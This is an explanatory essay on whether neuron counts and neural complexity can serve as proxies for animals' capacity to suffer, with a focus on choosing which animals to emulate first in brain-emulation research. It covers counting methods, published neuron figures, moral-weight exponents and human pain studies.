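# Neuron count and neural complexity as proxies for the capacity to suffer

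## Why emulation work might start with the smallest brains

An animal's neuron count is the number of nerve cells in its nervous system. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives a range from four to six neurons in the microscopic parasite *Intoshia variabili* to about 257 billion in an elephant. People who want to compare the welfare of very different animals sometimes use this number as a proxy for the capacity to suffer, which they cannot measure. Others prefer measures of neural complexity, which describe how the cells connect and behave together as well as how many there are.

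Brain emulation is the attempt to reproduce an animal's nervous system in software. The people doing it have to pick an animal to start with, and a proxy for the capacity to suffer can help them choose.

### From neuron to emulation

A neuron receives signals from other neurons, mostly across tiny junctions called synapses, and usually sends out a brief electrical pulse when enough of them arrive together. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Making one destroys the brain, because technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The map shows which cells connect to which, but very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly one cell affects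 another. Modellers therefore also need recordings of neural activity in living animals to set the strength and timing of these effects in their models.

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a particular nervous system, neuron by neuron. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguished emulation, which has to reproduce the internal steps that lead to a result, from simulation, which only has to match the result. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model would write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either contain the memory or report that it was missing. Existing models fall far short of this. As of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's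 neurons at once, so even models of very small animals involved a good deal of guesswork.

Emulations raise a worry about suffering because they copy the brain's internal steps. If pain depends on how neurons interact and not on what they are made of, a program that reproduces those interactions should be in pain whenever the animal would be. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, calls the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with the treatment of real animals. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports an objection to the premise that only the interactions matter. It comes from Eric Mandelbaum, who thinks consciousness may depend on how living neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. If it does, a model that copied the brain only down to whole neurons would not be conscious.

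Opinions already differ on whether a digital fruit fly brain might be sentient. Michael Andregg's company, Eon Systems, connected one to a simulated body. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Andregg says that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but that the company takes the possibility seriously. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026), the blogger Matt Webb feels queasy about the playful projects that followed the release of a new fly map, though he thinks the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient.

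Several philosophers fear that researchers will create suffering in software without being able to tell. Chomanski notes that their remedies range from the ban on artificial consciousness research that Thomas Metzinger proposes to milder precautions. Starting emulation work with very small brains looks like one of the milder precautions.

### A rule with an engineering past

The usual rule is to start with the simplest nervous system. Researchers begin with the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, then go on to the fruit fly, the mouse and finally the human. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the neuron count rises about 500-fold from worm to fly, 500-fold again from fly to mouse, and 1,200-fold from mouse to human.

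Starting with the smallest brains is appealing as a way to limit suffering. The earliest emulations will probably have the most faults, and making the worst mistakes on a worm seems to risk less suffering than making them on a mouse. But this order was proposed for other reasons.

Sandberg and Bostrom set a technical test at each stage. An emulated snail or insect would show whether the method can produce appropriate behaviour, including responses the animal had learned before the scan. A mouse or rat would show that the method works on mammalian anatomy, and a larger mammal would show how well memory and individuality survive the process. They were willing to skip the worm and begin with a more complex invertebrate. The 2007 workshop behind their roadmap deliberately excluded ethics.

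The later technical literature is much the same. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend detailed work on the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fly to "de-risk" larger projects, so that nobody spends large sums on a mouse before knowing which biological details matter. They state that they do not examine ethics. Davy Deng, a doctoral student profiled by the McGovern Institute at MIT, calls studying a small worm's nervous system the most scientifically grounded path to emulation.

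In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, Logan Thrasher Collins (2018) argues for starting with insects partly because a working virtual insect would persuade funders that larger brains are worth attempting. Collins also discusses consciousness, but the reasoning is almost opposite to the welfare argument for starting with small brains. Collins thinks an insect emulation may very well be conscious, and that it therefore offers a chance to work out ethical guidelines before anyone emulates a human.

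Around the time of the 2014 paper, journalists mostly reported Sandberg's views as a forecast. In Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, Sandberg predicts that the first attempts will use animals with well-defined nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, followed by mice. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes two protections, virtual painkillers and the removal of pain systems from the model, and a laboratory could use either on any animal in any order. The same interview contains a trace of the intuition behind the rule. Sandberg recalls switching off an office computer one evening and wondering whether deleting the neural network on it amounted to killing something. Sandberg decided that it did not, because the network was simpler than a bacterium's metabolism, though a "sufficiently complex network" might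 be worth caring about.

Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* predicts that an emulated worm or insect will cause little concern, because even strict laboratories face few restrictions on what they do to invertebrates. This reason concerns regulation and would hold whether or not insects feel pain.

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends a "phased approach" to AI systems in general, in which organisations study the systems they have already built and move gradually towards ones that are more likely to be conscious or may have richer experiences. The stated purpose is to avoid building something with a much richer inner life than its makers realise. Using this approach to justify emulating a worm before a fly, and a fly before a mouse, would require a further argument linking neuron count to experience.

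Starting with the simplest brains is mainly a technical habit, to which one can add a welfare argument. It may also be a good welfare rule, since an order that saves money could also spare suffering, but the engineering case for it isn't evidence that it does. People who apply the same order to ethics can reach odd conclusions. In *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation*, a survey that runs from worm to macaque, Collins attributes optimism and playfulness to bees but raises ethical implications only when he gets to the rat, a "potentially sentient" mammal.

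Sources disagree about which brains are simplest. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* lists five "increasingly complex organisms" and puts the larval zebrafish below the fruit fly. Collins puts the zebrafish after the bees and notes that its brain has much more in common with a mammal's than an invertebrate's brain does. Either order is workable for an engineer, but the difference matters more to someone concerned about pain, because similarity to mammals is a common reason for thinking that fish feel it.

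### Five terms

Judging the rule as a welfare rule takes some vocabulary, and the words are easy to run together.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Almost everyone agrees that a dog is sentient and a football is not. This difference is why it is cruel to kick a dog but not a football. Valence is how good or bad an experience is for the one who has it. Enjoying a sip of coffee has positive valence, and scalding one's tongue on it has negative valence.

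Nociception is the detection of damaging stimuli by nerves, and it can occur without any felt pain. People who touch a hot pan usually pull their hand away before it hurts, because the spinal cord triggers the reflex without input from the brain. This distinction matters for simple animals, because a worm that recoils from heat certainly has nociception but may or may not feel pain.

An individual's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst it can feel at any one time. A person's might run from the happiest hour of a wedding day to the worst hour with a kidney stone. Researchers usually give an animal's range as a fraction of the human one, so an animal with a range a tenth as wide has a welfare range of 0.1.

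Moral weight is how much an individual's welfare counts in a comparison with that of others. Someone who pays a vet to treat a cat and then swats a fly is applying moral weights, perhaps without thinking about them. Moral weight need not follow from welfare range, because two people could agree exactly on how bad a fly's worst moment is and still disagree about how much it should count. Reducing Suffering's *Is brain size morally relevant?* starts from the strong intuition that every individual deserves equal consideration, notes that this works well among humans because most of them have similar brains, and considers how to extend it to animals.

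### What the rule takes for granted

With these terms it is possible to take the welfare version of the rule apart. It needs all of the following to be true, at least roughly:

- Small brains have few neurons.
- Few neurons mean a low probability of sentience, that is, it is unlikely on the evidence that the animal is sentient at all.
- Few neurons mean weak feelings, if there are any.

The link between brain size and neuron count is the safest of these, though it is looser than it seems. According to the figures in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly but 10,000 times the brain volume, or about twenty times as much volume per neuron. Brain volume and neuron count both rank fly, mouse and human in the same order, but the ratios between the species differ widely depending on which measure is used. A strict ranking by neuron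 count also puts the elephant above the human.

Either of the remaining two assumptions could be true without the other. Suppose sentience requires a particular arrangement of neurons that is compact enough to fit inside a bee. A bee would then be about as likely to feel something as a mouse, and its neuron count would not help estimate the odds. Its feelings might still be faint if the strength of a feeling depends on how many cells take part in it. In that case, a laboratory that started by emulating bees would probably do some harm whenever it ran the emulation through something unpleasant, but the harm would be mild.

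Suppose instead that most tiny nervous systems feel nothing, so a low neuron count is a reason to doubt sentience, but that any animal that does feel, feels at full strength. Reducing Suffering opens with Shakespeare's lines about the trodden beetle, which "finds a pang as great / As when a giant dies". A reader can doubt that beetles feel anything and still accept that their pain would be this great if they did. A laboratory that starts with insects would then most likely harm nobody, but it would run a small risk of causing agony as bad as a mouse's. "Low risk" could describe both this laboratory and the one with the faintly feeling bees, although their risks differ. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* lists the likelihood of consciousness and the richness of experience as separate grounds for caution, which avoids this confusion.

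The rule also ignores quantity. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single graphics processor can run a model of an entire insect-scale nervous system, and Webb links to a catalogue of hundreds of fly demos that people have made for fun. People can copy small emulations most freely. If each feels even a little, the total could be large, and ranking animals one by one will not show it.

Before anybody builds the emulations, a funder or ethics committee has to rank the candidate animals individually by welfare risk. The list might include the nematode, the fruit fly, the honeybee, a spider, the larval zebrafish and the mouse. Ranking them means judging how likely each animal is to be sentient and how bad its experiences could get if it is. Sorting the list by neuron count takes a few minutes with published figures. Sorting it by the evidence of sentience takes much longer and may produce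 a different order. If the orders differ, the funder or committee will have to decide which one to act on.

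## Counting neurons and turning the count into a weight

A committee that sorts animals by neuron count relies on published counts. Some of these are excellent, but papers repeated others for years before anyone checked them. For several animals, the figure also depends on which parts of the body are included. These problems matter more when the count is turned into a weight, because an error in the count then becomes an error in the weight given to the animal's suffering.

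### Dissolving brains and tracing cells

Researchers used to count neurons by cutting a brain into thin slices and counting the cells under a microscope. This was slow, and estimates based on a sample of the slices were inaccurate if the cells were unevenly distributed. In 2005 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel avoided this problem with a method called the isotropic fractionator. Researchers grind the brain into a liquid, mix it until it is uniform, and count the cells in a few small samples. Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, calls the liquid "brain soup".

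Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, did this with fruit flies. They dissected out the brains, soaked them in a fixative, and added a dye that sticks to DNA and an antibody that sticks only to neurons. Then they warmed the brains to soften them and ground them with a pestle. Grinding breaks the cells open but leaves each nucleus, the capsule that holds a cell's DNA, intact. They put the liquid on a slide marked with a grid, counted the glowing nuclei in five squares, and scaled the result up to the full volume. They counted each nucleus with both stains as a neuron. Counts from single brains varied by about 25 percent, so they ground up three brains at a time and divided by three, which cut the variation to about 8 percent.

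The researchers arrived at a total of 199,380 neurons. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Fruit Flies and Mosquitos Are 'Brainier' Than Most People Suspect*, they had first traced the citations for earlier figures from paper to paper without finding any proof.

The method is accurate only if every nucleus survives the grinding and every cell has exactly one. These conditions usually hold, but *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a review of how insects and their relatives navigate, mentions a tiny wasp with only 215 brain neurons that have a nucleus. Most of this wasp's neurons lose their nuclei as it matures, so counting nuclei would give a flying insect fewer neurons than a nematode.

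The other way to count neurons is to make a connectome and count the cells in it. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025) reports 166,691 neurons in it. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives 139,255 for a female fly's brain without the cord. An earlier version of that map had only 127,978, mainly because it lacked some of the light-sensing cells.

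The dissolved fly brains seem to have had more neurons than a traced brain and nerve cord together. The traced maps deserve more trust, since tracing counts every neuron, while the dissolving method extrapolates from a few squares on a slide. Raji and Potter's figures are also slightly inconsistent. They counted the central brain and the optic lobes (the parts that process vision) in separate flies, and the two counts add up to about 208,000 neurons, 9,000 more than their count for the whole brain. For most animals, though, there is no connectome, and dissolving the brain is the best method available.

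### The published figures

Respectable sources differ widely on how many neurons a honeybee has. BioNumbers' database entry *Number of neurons in brain* gives 960,000, credited to a 2001 review. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 for a worker. Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera*, counted cells in dissolved brains from about thirty species of ants, bees and wasps. An extract posted by the forum user albertcardona gives their honeybee result as about 613,000 cells, compared with 850,000 from older work on brain slices. Their count includes every kind of cell, so the number of neurons must be lower.

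Godfrey and Gronenberg's *Ant brains* gives a range of roughly 50,000 to 150,000 brain cells for an ant, depending on species and body size. Some calculations of moral weight use 250,000, which is well above that range.

The chicken figure below comes from Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Chicken counts can involve shortcuts. For *Neuronal and non-neuronal scaling across brain regions*, researchers counted neurons in the right half of three brain regions, doubled the result, and left out the rest of the brain because another study needed part of it intact. The human and elephant figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), for which researchers dissolved the brain of one adult male African elephant.

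| Animal | Neurons | What the figure covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system | Complete anatomical map |
| Ant | 50,000 to 150,000 | Brain, all cell types | Godfrey and Gronenberg |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | Brain of one female | *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* |
| Honeybee | About 810,000 | Brain of a worker | *Arthropod spatial cognition* |
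| Cockroach | 1.2 million | Brain | *Arthropod spatial cognition* |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Brain | Commonly quoted estimate |
| Chicken | 220 million | Brain | Shriver |
| Octopus | About 500 million | Whole nervous system | Commonly quoted estimate |
| Crow | About 1.5 billion | Brain | Commonly quoted estimate |
| Human | 86 billion | Brain | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| African elephant | 257 billion | Brain of one male | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |

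Most of the differences in neuron count between these animals are much larger than the disagreements over any one animal's count. A honeybee has more neurons than a fruit fly and fewer than a cockroach, whichever honeybee estimate is used. Ants and fruit flies are harder to rank because the fly's count falls within the range for ants, and *A single-cell transcriptomic atlas tracking the neural basis of division of labour* describes the brain cell numbers of socially advanced ants as comparable to a fruit fly's.

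### Which neurons to include

The table mixes counts for whole nervous systems with counts for brains alone. This hardly matters for humans, because the spinal cord has few neurons compared with the brain, but it changes how an octopus ranks against a chicken. About two thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. An octopus has more than twice as many neurons as a chicken if the arms are included, but only around 170 million, fewer than the chicken, if they are left out.

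Visual neurons pose a similar problem in insects. About half of a fruit fly's neurons are in its optic lobes. Most ants rely much less on sight, and Godfrey and Gronenberg estimate that the visual centres make up only about 2 percent of a typical worker's brain. Someone who thinks that processing images has little to do with suffering might leave these cells out. On Raji and Potter's figures, that reduces the fly's count from about 199,000 neurons to 101,000, while the ant's count stays almost the same. An ant with 150,000 brain cells would then have a higher count than the fly instead of a lower one.

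The elephant is the most extreme case. Its brain has three times as many neurons as a human's, but 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer usually associated with thought and perception, has only a third as many neurons as a human's. The human cerebellum figure below is the total of 86 billion minus the neurons in the other parts of the brain.

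| Part counted | Human (billions) | Elephant (billions) | Elephant as a multiple of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 86 | 257 | 3.0 |
| Cerebellum | 69 | 250.7 | 3.6 |
| Cerebral cortex | 16.3 | 5.6 | 0.34 |
| Everything else | 0.7 | 0.7 | About 1 |

If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, an elephant counts for three humans, a third of a human or one human, depending on which row of the table is used. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* suggests that the elephant's cerebellum may be so big partly because of the trunk, which contains about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle. If so, much of the elephant's larger neuron count comes from having a complex trunk.

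The human brain also has most of its neurons, about four fifths, in the cerebellum. A very small number of people are born without one. They tend to walk unsteadily and speak unclearly, and many have learning difficulties, but they can hold a conversation and nobody doubts that they feel pain. They would have about 17 billion neurons, so a weight proportional to the total would value their pain at a fifth of anyone else's, which is very hard to accept. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues note that the cerebellum exchanges signals with the entire cortex and contributes to cognition, but these people are a strong reason not to let it determine most of the weight.

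Counting only cortical neurons would solve this problem but create a worse one for emulation research, because nematodes, flies and bees have no cerebral cortex and would all score zero. Anyone who ranked them by that score would be assuming that they cannot suffer, when the ranking is supposed to help judge whether they can. Only a count of neurons in the brain or the whole nervous system can rank the animals that researchers will emulate first.

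### Wrong numbers in circulation

Even with an agreed definition, mistakes get into the weights. Rethink Priorities published a table of neuron counts as fractions of the human count, which listed the ratio for bees as 0.0000013. Since humans have about 86 billion neurons, that ratio would give a bee about 112,000, which would be reasonable for an ant. The correct ratio for bees is close to 0.00001.

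The same organisation used 0.00001 for silkworms. The paper behind that figure compared about 100,000 neurons in a silkmoth with about 10 billion in a human, but a human has nearly ten times that many. Together the two mistakes gave a silkworm almost eight times as many neurons as a bee, when the ratio should have been roughly the reverse.

Neuron counts for farmed fish are harder to correct, because no good count exists for most of them. People usually rely on counts from guppies, zebrafish and other fish weighing a few grams or less. An online calculator that ranks foods partly by animal suffering gives a three-kilogram salmon the zebrafish figure of 10 million neurons. A curve fitted to 131 species predicts 1.9 billion, but most of the large animals used to fit it are birds and mammals, which have much bigger brains than fish of the same weight. A rough correction for this lowers the salmon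 estimate to 130 million.

Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025) provide some better evidence in *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*. They raised Mozambique tilapia in identical tanks holding 15, 30, 60 or 120 fish and dissolved the brains of 80 of them to count the neurons. None of the fish weighed more than 34 grams, yet the highest count was 16.4 million neurons, well above the calculator's figure for a salmon about ninety times heavier. Extending their curve to three kilograms gives roughly 150 million. This extrapolation is crude because salmon are a different species, but the result is close to the corrected estimate. Better figures shouldn't be hard to get, since *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* has already used the soup method on trout.

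The tilapia also make it unclear what a species' neuron count means, because individual counts varied so widely. The lowest count among the 80 fish was about 584,000, so the highest was 28 times greater, and the fish in less crowded tanks grew larger and had more neurons. If each fish's moral weight were proportional to its own neuron count, a farmer could reduce that weight by crowding the tank.

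Giving every member of a species the average avoids this, but the average depends on which individuals were sampled. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, found an average of 1.44 million brain cells in females of one desert bee species and 0.80 million in the smaller type of male. Neuron counts can't simply be inferred from body size either. Teles and colleagues cite work on mice and chickens in which larger individuals did not reliably have more neurons.

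### The multiplier

The simplest way to use a neuron count is to estimate how much an animal's welfare would change, then multiply that by the animal's neuron count as a fraction of a human's. Brian Tomasik, who wrote the essay on brain size at Reducing Suffering, was one of the early writers to consider weighting animals by brain size. Shriver names several others who have endorsed some version of the idea. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears proposed it in 2020 as a way to include animals in cost-benefit analysis. They compared it to economists' use of consumption as a stand-in for human well-being.

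The philosopher William MacAskill calls the multiplier "a very rough heuristic" in *What We Owe the Future*. The idea is that pain involving a given number of neurons should matter equally whether those neurons belong to one human or to four hundred chickens. Shriver stresses that these writers offer the count as a proxy, in some cases only until a better one is found, and that none of them thinks neurons determine moral weight directly.

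Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, applied the idea to diet. By Alexander's figures, someone who gets a certain share of their calories from chicken kills about 84 chickens a year, and could get the same calories from 0.6 of a cow. Does the cow matter so much more that chicken is still the kinder choice? Alexander noted that cows have about six times as many cortical neurons as chickens, and rounded generously up to a weight of 20 chickens per cow. The 0.6 of a cow then counts as 12 chickens, and beef still causes far less harm. A cow would have to count for about 140 chickens to reverse this, so nobody needs an exact neuron count to reach the conclusion. (The count wasn't exact anyway. Shriver points out that it came from "cow-sized ruminants".)

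MacAskill's use of the multiplier is more sensitive to the numbers. According to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, MacAskill calculated that humans outweigh all farmed animals by 30 to 1 in total neurons, and that wild fish outweigh humans by 17 to 1. These totals include many fish, and MacAskill assumed that a farmed fish has about 20 million neurons. If the true average were 130 million, the ratio of human to farmed-animal neurons would fall to around 20 to 1.

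In a smaller example, Shriver compares a policy that would raise the welfare of 10 humans from six to eight on a ten-point scale with one that would do the same for 5,000 chickens. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so a unit of chicken welfare counts for 1/390, or 0.002564, of a unit of human welfare. The humans gain 10 × 2 = 20 units. Shriver gives the chickens 12.82 units and concludes that the policy for humans is better.

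The method is clear, but the arithmetic is wrong. The figure of 12.82 leaves out the factor of 2, and 5,000 × 2 × 0.002564 is 25.64. The corrected calculation favours the chickens, and the two policies are equal at 3,900 birds.

### Changing the exponent

So far the weight has fallen in step with the neuron count, so that a tenth of the neurons means a tenth of the weight. Nothing in the idea requires this. A more general formula is

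weight = (animal's neurons ÷ human neurons)^exponent

The scaling exponent is the power to which one raises the ratio. An exponent of 1 gives the multiplier that Shriver describes. An exponent of 0 gives every animal with any neurons a weight of 1, the same as a human. For exponents between 0 and 1, the weight falls more slowly than the neuron count. An animal with a tenth as many neurons as another has a tenth of its weight at an exponent of 1, about a third at 0.5 and about two thirds at 0.188.

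For the worm, the ratio is 302 ÷ 86 billion, or about 0.0000000035, which is its weight at an exponent of 1. At 0.5 the weight is the square root of the ratio, about 0.00006, and at 0.188 it is 0.026. The table below gives the corresponding weights for a fly with 139,255 neurons, a mouse with 70 million and the elephant.

| Animal | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 0.0000000035 | 0.00006 | 0.026 |
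| Fruit fly | 0.0000016 | 0.0013 | 0.082 |
| Mouse | 0.00081 | 0.029 | 0.26 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| African elephant | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

A human counts as much as nearly 300 million worms in the first column and about 39 in the last. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the exponent, which cannot be measured directly.

The exponent 0.188 comes from fitting the formula above to welfare ranges that Rethink Priorities had already estimated for a number of species, using much more than neuron counts. If the formula were exactly right, plotting the logarithm of each welfare range against the logarithm of each neuron ratio would give a straight line with the exponent as its slope. The actual points scatter around a line. The best fit that passes through the human point, where both ratios are 1, has a slope of 0.188 and explains 78.6 percent of the variance in the estimates.

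This makes 0.188 a summary of one organisation's judgements. It's useful for guessing what they might imply about an animal Rethink Priorities didn't assess, but it isn't independent evidence that they are right. Such guesses are also less reliable for very small nervous systems. The animal with the fewest neurons in the set was a shrimp, with an assumed count of about 86,000. The worm has nearly 300 times fewer, so its weight of 0.026 depends on the line continuing far below the range of the data.

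Every column of the table ranks the animals in the same order. Any positive exponent would do the same, because raising two positive numbers to the same positive power never changes which is larger. On a logarithmic scale, the exponent only stretches or shrinks the distances between animals. A fly outranks a worm and a mouse outranks a fly whether the exponent is 1 or 0.188. The elephant also stays above the human, so anyone who wants to change that result would have to count different neurons rather than choose another exponent.

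A low exponent also makes counting errors less serious. Raising the estimate for a fruit fly from 100,000 neurons to 200,000 doubles its weight at an exponent of 1, but adds only about 14 percent at 0.188. The mistake in the bee ratio shrinks from a factor of about 7 to less than 1.5.

The agreement about order holds for individuals but not for whole populations. According to Reason, about 25 billion chickens are alive at any one time. Together they count as much as 64 million humans at an exponent of 1, 1.3 billion at 0.5, and 8.1 billion at 0.188, which is roughly the world's human population.

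Emulation raises the same issue, because software is easy to copy. Suppose a laboratory can run either one mouse emulation or 100 copies of a fly emulation, and that each emulation would count as much as the living animal. At an exponent of 1, the flies together have a fifth of the mouse's weight. At 0.5 they have more than four times its weight, and at 0.188 about 31 times.

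## Testing the arguments that more neurons mean more suffering

Using any exponent above 0 assumes that an animal with more neurons can suffer more. Shriver found little explicit argument for this assumption in the literature, and so had to reconstruct some of the reasoning.

An argument that more neurons mean more suffering might support either of two claims. The threshold claim is that an animal needs a certain number of neurons to feel anything, and that neurons beyond that number make no difference. The sliding-scale claim is that each additional neuron lets an animal suffer slightly more. Counting a fly's pain as a fixed fraction of a mouse's requires a sliding scale, but a threshold is enough to judge whether a worm is less likely than a mouse to feel anything.

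### Agreement with common intuitions

Most people care more about chimpanzees than dogs, more about dogs than chickens, and more about chickens than fruit flies. Ranking these animals by neuron count gives the same order. If a measure gives sensible results for familiar animals, it may be reasonable to trust it for unfamiliar ones. For example, someone with no intuition about how much to care about mink could use their neuron count as a guide.

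The elephant is an obvious exception, but a rough proxy can have a few exceptions. Shriver's more serious worry is that the intuitions may be wrong. People also find chimpanzees cuter than pigs, pigs cuter than chickens, and chickens cuter than shrimp, so a cuteness score would match many moral intuitions too, but it would be an awful way to measure suffering.

People also have a motive to give little weight to small animals because, as Tomasik notes in the Reducing Suffering essay, taking insects seriously makes life much harder. Tomasik also sees a bias in the other direction. People who picture consciousness as an invisible extra that a brain either has or lacks tend to assume that every conscious brain has the same amount.

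Intuitions are also weakest for the animals on which emulation researchers most need guidance. Hardly anyone has a considered view on whether a fruit fly matters more than a nematode, so for these animals there is no intuition to check the neuron count against.

### Intelligence

The argument with the most research behind it is based on intelligence. Animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and more intelligent animals supposedly matter more. Absolute brain size seems to predict cognitive ability better than brain size relative to the body. Capuchin monkeys have very large brains for their body size, but gorillas, whose brains are larger in absolute terms, outperform them.

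Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth, whom Shriver quotes, object that if absolute brain size determined intelligence, horses would be more intelligent than chimpanzees. They prefer to compare how much information brains can process in a given time, which depends not only on the number of neurons but also on how many connections they have, how far apart they are and how fast signals travel between them. Small brains have an advantage here because their tissue uses energy faster and can sustain more signals per second. Researchers who listed the distinct behaviours of several dozen species counted 59 in honeybee workers and 22 in North American moose, although such counts depend on what the observer treats as a separate behaviour.

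Other things being equal, extra neurons probably add processing power, and Shriver accepts this. The claim that greater intelligence means more suffering is much weaker. Most people don't think that a toddler's broken arm matters less than a professor's. Intelligence changes what a creature suffers from, but it doesn't reliably make the suffering better or worse. It can reduce suffering, as when a person in a dentist's chair knows that the drilling will end in ten minutes, while a dog at the vet doesn't know when its treatment will end. It can also add to suffering, because the person may have dreaded the appointment for a week.

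### Stronger feelings

A defender of neuron counts can argue that more neurons directly produce more feeling, without appealing to intelligence. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne thinks humans probably have a greater capacity for pain and pleasure than mice because they have more of the relevant neurons and receptors. Tomasik notes that the brain's "hedonic hotspots", small regions that amplify pleasure, measure about a cubic centimetre in humans and a cubic millimetre in rodents. This thousandfold difference roughly matches the difference in total neurons.

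Tomasik also relays a thought experiment from Robert Wiblin, in which a "Mouse+" has the same brain as a mouse with a lot of extra machinery attached. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can and more, so it seems odd to give the additions no weight.

*Experience size* offers a version of the argument that doesn't require any feeling to be more intense. It treats an experience as everything one subject feels at once, including a field of vision, pressure all over the body and an internal monologue. A larger experience might contain more welfare even if each part of it feels the same. A burn across the whole back is worse than an equally hot burn on a fingertip, and the obvious difference is the area burned.

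Whether this helps with animals depends on what the extra neurons do. Shriver imagines two people who get the same joy from eating blueberries, although one of them notices far subtler variations in taste. Experiments have also separated the sensory detail of pain from its unpleasantness. If the extra neurons in Mouse+ sharpen its eyesight, an electric shock may hurt it exactly as much as before.

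The amount of brain involved in an experience can also be a poor guide to how strong the feeling is. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield compares consciousness to a dimmer switch, with larger groups of neurons active together when a person is more conscious. But she notes that these groups shrink in the cortex during pleasures in which people lose their sense of self, and those are some of the most intense feelings people have.

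### What pain research in humans shows

Humans can say how much something hurts, which makes them the best species for testing whether pain increases with brain tissue or brain activity. The results for tissue conflict. *Individual pain sensitivity is associated with resting-state cortical activities in healthy individuals* describes one study in which healthy people who were more sensitive to pain had a thicker cortex in several regions. In another, people who gave higher pain ratings had less dense grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies. Both studies found correlations in the primary somatosensory cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, but they were positive in the first study and negative in the second.

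A larger study, *The association between areas of secondary hyperalgesia and volumes of the caudate nuclei*, used brain scans of 121 healthy men and did not confirm earlier reports that people with less grey matter are more sensitive to pain.

Researchers most often find that people with chronic pain have lost tissue in brain regions associated with pain. Alshuft, Condon and colleagues (2016), in *Cerebral Cortical Thickness in Chronic Pain Due to Knee Osteoarthritis*, examined 40 people with painful knees and 30 healthy people. The cortex was thinner in those who had been in pain longer, though mainly outside the usual pain regions, and its thickness was unrelated to people's sensitivity to pressure.

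Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because pain may itself alter the brain. In one experiment, eight days of painful stimulation increased the grey matter of healthy volunteers in several regions. Findings of this general kind, which link grey matter volume to psychological measures, also rarely replicate in large samples, as Kharabian Masouleh, Eickhoff and colleagues (2022) note in *Empirical facts from search for replicable associations between cortical thickness and psychometric variables*, citing their earlier work. None of these studies counted neurons, and a cortex can be thicker because its neurons are larger or have more connections.

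Brain activity is more informative. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained a machine-learning program to recognise physical pain from brain scans with more than 90 percent accuracy. According to *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, the pattern it learned distinguished pain from harmless warmth, from the anticipation or memory of pain, and from distressing pictures related to social rejection. An opioid painkiller weakened the pattern. More activity predicts more pain in some of the pattern's regions, but *Brain mediators of negative affect-induced physical symptom reporting in patients* explains that less activity predicts more pain in others.

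So pain isn't simply a matter of the whole brain becoming more active, and Shriver concludes that the arrangement of the activity matters more than its amount. This is a fair reading, but Wager's result doesn't rule out a link between pain and the amount of activity. The regions that became more active might produce more pain when more of their neurons fire. The drop in activity elsewhere might have been in processes unrelated to pain.

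Shriver also wrote that scans could not show which of two people was in more pain. The evidence at the time supported this. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation* (2022), Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues exposed 101 people to heat of 48°C. The participants rated their pain from 0.07 to 10 on a ten-point scale, but the researchers found no brain activity that tracked these differences, and Wager's pattern did not track them either.

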